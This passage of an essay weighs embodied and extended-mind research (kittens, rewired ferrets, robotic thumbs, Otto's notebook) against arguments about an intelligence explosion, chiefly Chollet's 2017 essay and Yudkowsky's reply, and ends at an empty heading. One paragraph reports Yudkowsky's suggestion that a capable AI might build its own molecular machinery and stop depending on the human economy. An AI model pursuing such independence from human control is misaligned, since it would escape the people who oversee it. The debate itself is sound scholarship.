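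Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Bermejo and colleagues list several studies in which passive movement produced as much adaptation as active movement, and a few in which people adapted without moving at all. In a later version of the kitten experiment, some kittens sat still and watched toy cars race round a track, while others could start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups could judge depth on the cliff, although neither had walked in the light, so the passively moved kittens in the 1963 experiment may have been held back more by inattention than by lack of exercise. But Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that all of these kittens could move their heads and eyes, so they may have learned from those movements. Held and Hein did show that an animal with a normal brain and normal eyes can fail to develop normal visual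 skills, but researchers still dispute which kind of activity would have prevented this.

The neuroscientists Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur changed the brain's connections instead. In newborn ferrets, they redirected fibres from the eye into a pathway that normally carries signals from the ears to the auditory cortex, and in 2000 they reported how the animals behaved as adults. A rewired ferret might respond to a flash of light because it sees the light or because it hears it as a sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains how the team distinguished the two. They rewired only one side of the brain, and trained the ferrets to go one way for a light presented to the normal side and the other way for a sound. When they then presented a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. After the researchers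 destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals could still detect sounds but largely failed to detect those lights.

So cortex that would normally have served hearing was serving sight. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept this but doubt that the tissue had acquired a new ability. The task required the ferrets only to detect a light, and a region that detects sounds might do that with its existing processing. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* endorses a further caution, from the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, that the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones. Even if both points are right, a patch of cortex can work with a different sense organ from its usual one, at least if the change comes early enough. Makin and Krakauer's explanation also helps explain this flexibility, because it suggests that different parts of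 the cortex process their inputs in rather similar ways.

Adults can adapt to a new body part, too. *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (Kieliba, Clode and colleagues, 2021) reported on 20 people who trained for five days with a robotic extra thumb, worn on the side of the palm opposite the natural thumb and controlled by pressing with the big toes. Another 11 people wore a version that did not move. By the end, those who had trained could bring the robotic thumb to each fingertip far more accurately than at the start, even blindfolded, and mental arithmetic did not noticeably impair their ability to build a tower of blocks with it. Still, people who used only their own five fingers did better on most of the training tasks. The exceptions were tasks in which one hand had to do two jobs, such as holding a cup while stirring it.

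Basic control of an extra thumb takes very little practice. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *getting to grips with an extra thumb* (2024) describes a trial with 596 people aged 3 to 96, who had up to a minute to get used to the thumb. Only four could not use it, because it did not fit or they could not work the sensors with their feet.

The training also seemed to affect the brain. When Kieliba and colleagues scanned participants with the device off, the activity patterns for the natural fingers of that hand had become less distinct from one another. The change was small, and the direct comparison with the control group was not statistically significant. Twelve people returned for another scan seven to ten days after training. The change may have partly faded by then, but the result was ambiguous.

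Losing a limb seems to alter the brain's map of the body even less. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. When they tried to move their missing fingers, activity in the brain's hand area closely resembled that from before the operation. A classifier trained on the earlier scans could identify which missing finger a person was trying to move at well above chance, and the neighbouring map of the lips had not spread into the hand area. The sample is small, but earlier studies had compared amputees with other people, and so could not follow the same brain through the change. Nor does an artificial hand simply replace the lost one in the brain. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, the brains of prosthesis users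 represent the prosthesis as less like a hand than other people's brains do.

An adult brain can therefore learn to control a new device within minutes while its map of the original body hardly changes. This supports the isolated-brain view more than one might expect, since it shows that the same brain can use different bodies. But all of these animals and people developed in ordinary bodies, and a second thumb is a small addition to a hand, so the results provide little evidence about a brain that has never had an ordinary body.

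### Is the notebook part of the mind?

Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three possible claims about the kittens: that moving about merely makes learning easier, that it is causally necessary for learning, and that it is an inextricable part of the learning itself. The difference between the last two recurs throughout the tradition. The dependence claim is that thinking needs a body and surroundings, while the constitution claim is that they are part of the thinking. The constitution claim is much stronger, and dependence alone doesn't establish it. Hardly anyone concludes that the heart thinks just because the brain needs a blood supply.

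Clark and Chalmers gave the best-known argument for the constitution claim in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps the information he needs in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it.

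They counted only some of the things a person uses as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts its contents without checking, and accepted each entry when he wrote it. A library he visited twice a year would not qualify. They also cited research on the video game Tetris by Paul Maglio and Kirsh, who had criticised Brooks. Turning a falling block through 90 degrees on the screen takes a player about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about a second. Players often turn the block on the screen to find out whether it will fit, using the screen for a step they could have done in their heads.

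In 2001 the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a thing can be closely coupled to a process without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the air in the room warms, but the bending happens only in the strip. They later made the same point with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also gave positive reasons for locating the mind in the head. The marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on one, whereas thoughts, in their view, do not get all their meaning from such agreements. Human memory also has features that notebooks lack, such as retaining the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

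Clark answered that a pencil, like a single neuron, can be part of a system that thinks without thinking itself. In his view, coupling brings the notebook into the system, but the notebook counts as part of Otto's memory because of the role it plays there. He also argued that the quirks of human memory are not essential to having a memory, since someone whose brain retained every list perfectly would still have one. Clark had more difficulty with the point about meaning. He suggested that some of what happens in the head, such as picturing a diagram, also relies on agreed symbols, but Adams and Aizawa could reply that other thoughts give those symbols their meaning.

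This clears Clark and Chalmers of a simple fallacy, but leaves open how finely to describe the role of memory. The notebook is memory if the word means any information at hand to guide action, but not if it means what psychologists study, with its characteristic errors and patterns of forgetting. Both descriptions are useful, and it is not obvious that any fact would force a choice between them.

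Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to test whether moving oneself is part of perceiving or only a means to it. They blindfolded 35 pairs of people, who sat on opposite sides of a box and held devices that vibrated according to the distance of an object. Their task was to judge which of two objects was wider, one 5 centimetres wide and the other 8. A bar joined the two devices, and one person moved it while the other let it carry their hand, so both felt almost the same sensations. The study found no evidence that controlling the movement was part of perceiving. The test was weak, because several people said afterwards that they had used strategies that did not involve perceiving space. Even a positive result would not have settled much, because a person might need to control a movement to perceive with it without the movement being part of the perceiving.

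### Software and the machine that runs it

*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) finds traces of the old belief that the mind is separate from the body in present-day research. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that AI researchers have kept this belief in new terms, with software as the mind and hardware as the body, a view he calls computational dualism.

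In his notation, f₁ is a program, f₂ is the machine that interprets it, and f₃ is the reality in which it pursues its goals. How well the program does is

f₃(f₂(f₁))

A program (f₁) affects the world only through the behaviour of the machine that runs it, f₂(f₁). Suppose a program consists of the single digit 1, and its task is to steer a cart away from a cliff on the right. The program always succeeds on a machine that turns left when it reads a 1, and always sends the cart over the edge on a machine that turns right. How good the program is therefore depends on what runs it. Bennett takes this lesson from Leike and Hutter's proof about reference machines, and thinks it undermines claims about superintelligent software in general. He developed the point in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), where he describes hardware as a layer between the software and its surroundings, and in *What the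 F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), where the environment determines whether the resulting behaviour succeeds.

The problem is rarely noticeable in everyday computing because engineers ensure that different machines interpret a program in the same way. A chess program that wins on one laptop will win on another. But people built this agreement around the program, and it does not extend to f₃. The same trading program can make money in one market and lose it in another.

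Bennett instead treats the program, the hardware and everything else as parts of one environment. He defines a fact as the set of possible states of the environment in which it holds. A body or computer can express only some facts, which he calls its vocabulary. A task consists of situations and the correct responses to them, and a policy is a constraint on the possible responses. Learning means finding, from a few examples, a policy that stays correct in the larger task.

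Bennett argues that if all tasks are equally likely, a learner should choose the weakest policy that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the least. For a learner who has driven on only one street, "stop at red lights" fits every lesson so far, and so does "stop at red lights, and on all other streets drive at exactly thirty". The first policy rules out less, so it is less likely to be wrong on a new street.

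This yields an upper bound on intelligence. With a fixed vocabulary, no learner can do better than one that always finds the weakest correct policy, and any further gain requires a better vocabulary, which means different hardware or a different body. Bennett infers that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised". The bound does not fully support this conclusion, because it does not establish how far below it human beings are, and a machine could surpass us by an enormous margin without reaching it. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also doubtful, because the tasks people care about are a small and unusual selection. And a machine that could design hardware could extend its own vocabulary, although Bennett notes that a very large one might make tasks intractable.

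### What would have to improve

Good's argument works only if intelligence is located in the machine and changing the machine is enough to raise its intelligence. According to the constitution claim, intelligence is not located there. The dependence claim is that it may be, but that a better machine will achieve more only if its surroundings allow it.

If only the dependence claim is true, a better brain can gain a great deal wherever its surroundings contain more than the old brain could use. Someone who learns to read gets more out of a library without anyone adding a book, and a more capable research program could get more out of existing journals, simulators and laboratories. The gains end when the brain has used everything its surroundings offer, or when they supply new material too slowly. A navigator who could plot a position in a second would still have to wait for the bearings. How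 soon a self-improving machine would reach such a point depends on what it is working with, which can't be learned from the experiments on kittens and ferrets. Research on culture and collective knowledge is more relevant, because it examines how much of what people achieve comes from what others have left them.

If the constitution claim is true, the system that has to improve includes the program, its hardware, its instruments and perhaps the people who work with it. A seed AI that rewrote only its own code would be changing one part of that system. But a larger system also has more parts that can be improved. Otto could improve his memory in an afternoon by adding an index to his notebook, while Inga could not improve hers that quickly. A program can rewrite a software tool in minutes, but a new robot or chip factory takes months or years, and a research community may need a generation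 to change its habits. The whole system could improve quickly if the parts that limit it are ones that can change fast.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had done little for Engelbart's team because a mouse leaves the engineer's brain as it was. Clark and Chalmers could use the constitution claim to reply that a mouse and a set of linked documents, if the engineers constantly used and trusted them, might have become part of the engineers' minds, in which case those minds did improve. The team would have made the same progress either way. Counting the tools as part of the mind changes what A stands for in the growth equation, dA/dt = k·A^r, but not r, which depends on how much an improvement in any part of the system helps to produce the next one.

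## Chollet's objection of 2017 and the replies to it

In late 2017 Chollet used the idea of situated intelligence to argue against Good's argument in an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He was then an engineer at Google, known for Keras, a software library that had made neural networks much easier to build. Within weeks Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet discussed the argument again in a 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, where he made a weaker claim than the one in his essay's title.

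### The argument as a whole

Taken together, the essay and the interview give this argument:

1. People who predict an explosion take the isolated-brain view of intelligence.
2. Every intelligent system is specialised in some category of problems, so there is no general intelligence to improve.
3. A brain becomes intelligent only in a suitable body and culture, and much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions.
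4. So improving a brain alone gains little. Brain, body and environment have to develop together.
5. Civilisation already improves itself in this way, and each improvement exposes a new bottleneck somewhere else.
6. So AI will help civilisation to go on improving at roughly its present pace, and there will be no explosion.

Chollet calls the assumption in step 1 a "brain in jar". In the interview he described it as a pyramid, with the brain at the top giving orders, the body carrying them out, and the environment at the bottom. He said that real animals have no sharp line between the brain and the rest of the nervous system, or between the nervous system and the body. People also offload part of their thinking to notes, computer programs and other people.

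That sounds like the constitution claim, but step 4 needs only the dependence claim. Chollet compares improving a brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt. If the machines along the belt cannot work faster, the factory will not produce more goods, whether or not one counts the belt as part of the machines.

He also distinguished potential intelligence, which is how well a brain performs, from the intelligence a person expresses when a great ability meets a great problem. Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he had never met his problem. If intelligence means the expressed kind, it cannot belong to a brain alone, but that conclusion follows from the definition. Someone who fears an explosion can reply that potential intelligence is what will explode, and that the world has plenty of problems.

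For step 5, Chollet imagined a device whose engine pushes harder the faster the device accelerates. Air resistance would limit its speed, and without air, the speed of light still would. But limits like these would prevent an explosion only if they took effect early.

In reply to Chollet's "brain in jar" charge, Yudkowsky said he knew of no major technical writer who thought problem-solving could happen independently of its environment. He is right about what these writers believe, but Chalmers's capacity G and Solomonoff's equations leave out most of the environment, and "brain in jar" describes those simplifications fairly well.

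The essay's title was harder to defend. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies* (2017), found some valuable criticisms in it but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and thought Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as that of the most confident believers in an explosion. By 2019 Chollet was calling his view an intuition and saying he was not trying to prove anything. He agreed that recursive self-improvement is real and that one can accelerate any problem-solving process. When Fridman asked whether ability at one specific task could explode, he said it probably could, to some extent.

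That answer is a large concession, because Good's loop needs only one task, the design of AI. Chollet could reply that AI design relies on chips, data and the results of other sciences. But this is the bottleneck objection, which does not depend on his view of what intelligence is.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet wrote that the "no free lunch" theorem shows there is no general intelligence. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996. Suppose a learner sees the answers to some yes-or-no questions and has to guess the rest. If every possible set of answers is equally likely, every learner gets 50 per cent of the unseen answers right on average.

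One can prove a tiny case in a few lines. A function gives yes or no at each of three points, so there are eight possible functions. The learner has seen the first two points, and both were yes. Only two functions fit:

| Function | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |

All eight functions were equally likely at the start, so A and B are equally likely now. Guessing yes at point 3 is right if the function is A, and guessing no is right if it is B, so either guess is right half the time. Any other pair of answers would also have left two functions that differ only at point 3, so no rule for guessing can do better than a coin toss. The same reasoning works for larger cases. If the learner has seen 17 of 20 points, eight functions still fit, and at each unseen point four of them give yes and four give no.

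The proof also shows why the theorem does little to support Chollet's argument. When all functions are equally likely, what a learner has seen carries no information about what it has not seen, so a specialist would do no better than a generalist, and a human no better than an octopus. Aaronson called the theorem trivial for this reason, and thought citing it to establish the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

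Another version of the no free lunch theorem does not assume that all problems are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe it alongside Wolpert's in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Under this version, for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly. This rules out a learner that is best at everything, but it permits Good's machine, which only had to surpass people at the things people do.

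### Laplace's rule

Yudkowsky's main answer was that our world is not random in the way the theorem assumes. He illustrated it with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. Assume at the start that the coin's long-run share of heads, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

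(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 0.67. Someone who began by treating every sequence of flips as equally likely would still answer 0.5, even after a thousand heads in a row, when Laplace's rule would give 1001/1002.

The rule also changes the result for the three points. If "yes" counts as heads, the probability of three yeses is the average of θ³ over all values of θ, which is 1/4. The probability of two yeses followed by a no is the average of θ²(1 − θ), which is 1/12. A learner who has seen two yeses should therefore consider function A three times as likely as function B and give a third yes a probability of 75 per cent. The theorem is still true, but the learner has replaced its assumption with one under which past answers help predict the next.

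Yudkowsky then ranked several predictors by how many kinds of world they work in. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time but useless for one that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule can learn either coin's bias from a few hundred flips, but it ignores their order. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails without end, it settles on a probability of one third for heads every time, while a person soon predicts each flip correctly. The most general predictor in the ranking is a method that Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every sequence that a computer could generate and favours those with short programs, much as Legg and Hutter's formula favours simple environments, though no real computer can carry it out in full.

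A prediction rule can cover more kinds of world with little loss of accuracy. If the coin turns out to be fair, Laplace's rule soon gives predictions close to 0.5, so someone who used it would do only slightly worse than someone who had known from the start that the coin was fair.

To test whether real problems have this kind of regularity, Goldblum and colleagues tried to compress data from them. Random data hardly ever compress. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in a million has a description 21 or more bits shorter than itself. Using trained neural networks, the team compressed the labels in two well-known image collections and in most of a varied set of data tables. They also converted data tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for pictures, which still did provably better than chance even though the tables had none of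 the spatial structure of a picture.

So one learner can do useful work in subjects nobody designed it for. The evidence is biased, because people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. But they would also mostly use an AI on problems where they expect one, so the bias matters less than it might.

### General for which world?

Chollet's claim survives in part, because generality is always relative to a class of environments. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that human intelligence suits a particular but very broad class of problems, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. The Moon is unlike anywhere our ancestors lived, but past experience is still a guide to the future there. Human beings would fail too in a universe where an electron's charge now had nothing to do with its charge a moment ago.

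Chollet's position in 2019 was close to this. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that all intelligent systems have some generality but that each is specialised in one category of problems. For humans that category is human experience, so we learn languages easily and find it hard to picture events ten years away. So he and Yudkowsky differ over how wide the human category is and how much wider a machine's could be, which no theorem can settle.

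The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a similar argument in public in December 2025. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the quarrel that followed. LeCun gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because their brains search slowly and hold few positions in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting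 and gathering had invented chess at all.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive what we are missing. They also criticise Chollet for calling human intelligence "general" in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms.

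Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could run any learning program, so it would count as general too. The practical test is how much a system learns from limited experience. The infinitesimal fraction also proves little, because almost all possible functions have no pattern, and no machine could learn them from examples.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each one. This assumes that learning one task does not help with others, but Goldblum and colleagues found that real problems share a good deal of structure.

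Chess is better evidence for LeCun, because the game is simple and orderly and machines easily beat us at it. But our losses show limited skill more than a limited range of abilities. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun's critics answer that people can be generalists without being the best at every task.

The chess example also supports Good. If people are poor players compared with what is possible, then machines have room to surpass them, in chess and presumably elsewhere. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. They deny that general intelligence exists but still expect machines to outdo us, so step 2 of Chollet's argument does not by itself rule out an explosion. Chollet needs the stronger claim in step 3, that a brain is tied to one kind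 of body and one kind of upbringing.

### A human brain in the body of an octopus

Chollet asks what would happen if someone put a newborn human brain into an octopus and left it at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that the brain would learn to use the octopus's body or survive more than a few days. He argues that a human brain has built-in expectations about its body, including hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks, and eyes in a moving head, with a reflex that keeps the gaze steady as the head turns.

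Survival would be a poor test, since a newborn left alone in its own body would not live long either. The swap is also not clear-cut, because more than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a surgeon who replaced only the central brain would leave most of the nervous system in place. This fits Chollet's remark that there is no sharp line between brain and body, and it means the new brain might not have to control the arms in detail. The nearest real evidence, from the rewired ferrets and the robotic thumb, suggests only that built-in expectations leave some room for learning.

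In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky compares the part of the brain that controls movement to a predictor of coin flips. It might be like a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 and never learns, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 0.73 but can change. He suggests that another thousand flips would be enough to adjust the second rule's estimate to a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. After a thousand such flips, however, the estimate would still be about 0.13, nearly twice the true figure, and it would take ten thousand to bring it down to about 0.077. A strong built-in expectation can thus delay learning considerably without preventing it. Engineers can give a machine a weaker expectation than the one a baby is born with.

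Yudkowsky also points out that people do not rely on this one part of the brain. He expects that people at a console could learn to control a robot octopus, since they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution did not prepare them for. They could also write a program that learned to move the arms for them. Chollet might object that these people grew up in ordinary bodies, whereas he asked about a newborn. But a self-improving machine could give its successor a copy of everything it had learned, so the trained adult is the better comparison.

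### Children without a culture

Chollet's second case is feral children. He writes that children who grow up in the wild effectively become animals and cannot acquire language or human behaviour after they return, though he admits the evidence is scarce.

The evidence is also poor. The best-documented wild child, Victor of Aveyron, came out of the woods in southern France around 1800, at about twelve. The physician Jean Itard taught him for years, but he learned only to recognise some written words and barely to speak. Another physician, Philippe Pinel, thought Victor had been disabled from birth. Nobody can now tell whether that was why he could not speak, or perhaps why someone had abandoned him. Genie, whom the authorities in Los Angeles found in 1970 at the age of thirteen, had spent most of her childhood shut in one room. She later learned many words but never ordinary grammar. Her father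 had isolated, beaten and underfed her, so the lack of language was only one of several possible causes.

Deaf children provide better evidence, because many grow up healthy in caring families that do not sign. Those who first learn a sign language late in childhood usually master it less completely than those who learn it from birth. This supports Chollet's view that a human brain needs a certain kind of company at a certain age. But when schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together in the late 1970s, the children developed a new sign language that no adult had taught them. They needed one another to do this, but not a culture that already had the language.

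Yudkowsky accepts that children need a culture but denies that this reveals much about minds in general. Natural selection does not favor building in what every childhood already provides. Kittens need light to develop normal vision, but light does not contain the design of the visual system. If a tenth of our ancestors had grown up in total darkness, he argues, we would probably have evolved brains that could develop sight without light. Likewise, children's need for a culture does not show how much of human intelligence is stored in the culture or how much a designer could build in. Engineers also make many things that evolution never did, such as steel frames and wheels.

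Yudkowsky's general reply to both cases is that needing some experience does not mean needing much. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter. This exposes a gap in Chollet's argument, which gives no estimate of how much experience a machine would need. But Yudkowsky's three days is not an estimate either. It refers to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go far better than any human in that time. A program can simulate a Go board perfectly and play millions of games, but it cannot simulate a society or a chemistry laboratory that way.

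### One machine against a civilisation

Chollet also argues that no individual could design an AI more intelligent than a human being, but that a civilisation of billions might do it over centuries, with the help of books, computers and mathematics. He concludes that a superhuman AI could not design a better one by itself, "no more than any of us can".

Yudkowsky takes this to rest on the general premise that no single agent can get much further than civilisation on a problem civilisation has worked hard on. Chess is a counterexample, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov later won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky infers, much as Solomonoff did, that separate human brains combine inefficiently.

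That inference seems right, but Kasparov had studied other people's games since childhood, so he beat the crowd with civilisation's help. Chess is also a problem that one mind can take in whole, while an AI project needs chip designers, programmers, large stores of data and long experiments.

A simpler reply accepts Chollet's view that intelligence is largely social. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title, observed that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger than ours and ran faster. One copy of a program may be as limited as one person, but its owners can run a million copies that divide the work among themselves. Machines might then have a civilisation of their own. Barak expected progress to come more from better tools than from simulated people. He also thought that science was already accelerating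 because it uses its own products, which Chollet denies.

Even a million copies would have to wait for chips and experiments. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might become about 50 times faster, partly because the researchers would choose smaller experiments. If researchers simply alternate between thinking and waiting, a factor of 50 implies that they spend only about 2 per cent of their time waiting. If they spend half their time waiting, as in the earlier example of the three-month training run, the factor is just under 2. Chollet's claim implies a factor close to 1, which would mean that researchers spend almost all their time waiting. Both men seem too confident, and someone could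 measure how much of their time researchers actually spend waiting.

Chollet also wrote that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, because bottlenecks always stop it. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time, since people look for ways around shortages and often find them. This example refutes Chollet's general claim, but it doesn't show that improving one part of a system is enough to sustain such growth, because the economy's population, machinery and energy supply were all growing too.

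### Would the argument rule out human beings?

Yudkowsky's hardest question for Chollet is why his reasoning would not also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence is specialised for a chimpanzee's life. It depends on the animal's body and upbringing, and the forest limits what it can achieve. The same reasoning would suggest that an ape with a better brain would gain very little. But humans descend from apes that did evolve better brains, and humans have travelled to the Moon.

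Chollet's premises are as true of chimpanzees as they are of us, so the mistake must be in the step from "intelligence depends on its surroundings" to "a better brain gains little". This defeats the strongest form of his claim, that this dependence keeps any mind from going far beyond those that exist now. It also answers his warning that a brain with more intelligent parts will have more trouble coordinating them, since our ancestors presumably had the same trouble and still became more intelligent.

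Chollet can reply that humans did not reach the Moon by improving their brains alone. Skilled hands, language, teaching and tools developed along with the brain, which is what he means when he says that mind, body and environment have to evolve together. He makes the same point when he says that a clever human raised in the jungle would be only "a hairless ape". Barak puts the age of our species at about 200,000 years, and for nearly all of that time people with brains much like ours built no rockets. They first had to develop farming, writing, mathematics and metalworking, and much of this had to happen in order.

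The comparison with chimpanzees therefore does not count against one version of the claim, which is that a better mind can go very far, but only as fast as it can build up the knowledge, tools and institutions it needs. Speed matters here because it separates an explosion from ordinary progress. Yudkowsky answers that machines would not have to wait as long as we did. A program can copy what another program knows, while each human child has to learn everything from the beginning, and a machine built today would start with all existing science. He adds that a sufficiently capable AI might design its own molecular machinery and stop depending on the human economy. Copying would shorten the time spent on education, which is a large part of a human career. It would not shorten an experiment that takes a year to run, and the molecular machinery would itself need many experiments before it worked.

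## What gifted people, other species and groups show about brains and achievement

Chollet also argued from differences between people, and psychologists who followed gifted children into middle age have collected relevant data. He reasoned that if the brain largely determined problem-solving ability, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that no one else could, and might even take over the world. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, he granted that success rises with IQ up to a point, but saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than someone with an IQ of 130. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126 and that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124.

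An IQ score expresses a person's rank relative to other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. A score of 130 puts a person in roughly the top 2 per cent, and 170 in about the top one in 650,000. This does not mean that someone at 170 has 30 per cent more of anything than someone at 130. It is therefore unclear what proportion Chollet expects when he complains that people with exceptional IQs do not show "proportionally exceptional" attainment, but his claim that the benefit stops somewhere above 130 is clear enough to test.

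### Does the benefit stop?

In the early 1920s, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began the best-known study of gifted children. By 1928, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), he had enrolled 1,528 young people, nearly all of them Californian, including a core group of 643 with IQs of at least 135. He and his successors sent them questionnaires for the rest of their lives. Two-thirds earned a bachelor's degree, ten times the national rate, and 97 earned PhDs. In 1954, the men in the study who had white-collar jobs earned a median salary of $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for American men in such jobs generally. But none of the group won a Nobel prize, while two children Terman had tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics.

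Terman recruited haphazardly, had no comparison group, and helped several of his subjects get into universities, so his results are hard to interpret. The group's lack of Nobel prizes seems to favour Chollet. So does a report in Nautilus that the successful men in the group had much the same IQs as the unsuccessful ones. But everyone in the group had a high score, so their IQs varied too little to explain much of the difference in their success, however much IQ matters in the wider population.

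Nobel prizes are also too rare for their absence to mean much. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's selection from a population of 168,000 candidates and found that he was unlikely to pick out a future laureate. As a rough calculation, two laureates among 168,000 children is one in 84,000. Even if the children Terman chose had been twenty times as likely to win a prize, he could have expected only 0.36 laureates among his 1,528, with about a 70 per cent chance of getting none.

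The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the 1970s, is a better test. Its researchers gave twelve-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students about five years older, so that even very able children did not all score near the maximum. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports on 320 who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. By their mid-thirties, 44 per cent held doctorates, compared with about 23 per cent of people in the top 1 per cent of ability and 2 per cent of all Americans. Duke University separately identified 259 equally gifted children. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports that by age 40, 37 per cent of them held doctorates and 9 per cent held patents, compared with about 1 per cent of Americans who hold a patent.

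These figures come close to the comparison Chollet had in mind, because the top 1 per cent begins at an IQ of about 135 and the researchers estimate that nearly everyone in the most gifted groups scored 160 or more. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, also divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1 per cent into quarters by their scores at thirteen. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had done better than the bottom quarter on rare achievements such as patents and scientific publications. They report similar findings from research that controlled for the amount of education people had and the quality of their universities, and conclude that there is no level above which more ability stops helping. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed research on creativity and also found little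 consistent evidence for such a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and the thresholds they reported differed.

So there is evidence against Chollet's claim, but it concerns achievements such as doctorates, not the ones he cared about most, such as discovering the structure of DNA. High scores also attract encouragement and opportunities, so some of the advantage may come from how other people treat a child with a remarkable score. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compared people from the top 1 in 10,000 with graduate students who had not been chosen for a childhood test score. The students attended leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science, and the two groups were about equally successful by their mid-thirties.

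The link between ability and achievement is also weak. Wai and Brown cite an analysis of many studies that found a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science. That is equivalent to less than 4 per cent of the variation in achievement between people, though imperfect measurement lowers the figure. Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely makes someone influential, and gave the example of William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs.

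A single score also leaves out a lot. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 gifted adolescents who took additional tests of spatial ability. Those who later earned patents had tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning, and those who later published in the humanities the reverse. This gives the measurement objection some support even among people, who all have the same kind of brain.

### Counting the people at each level

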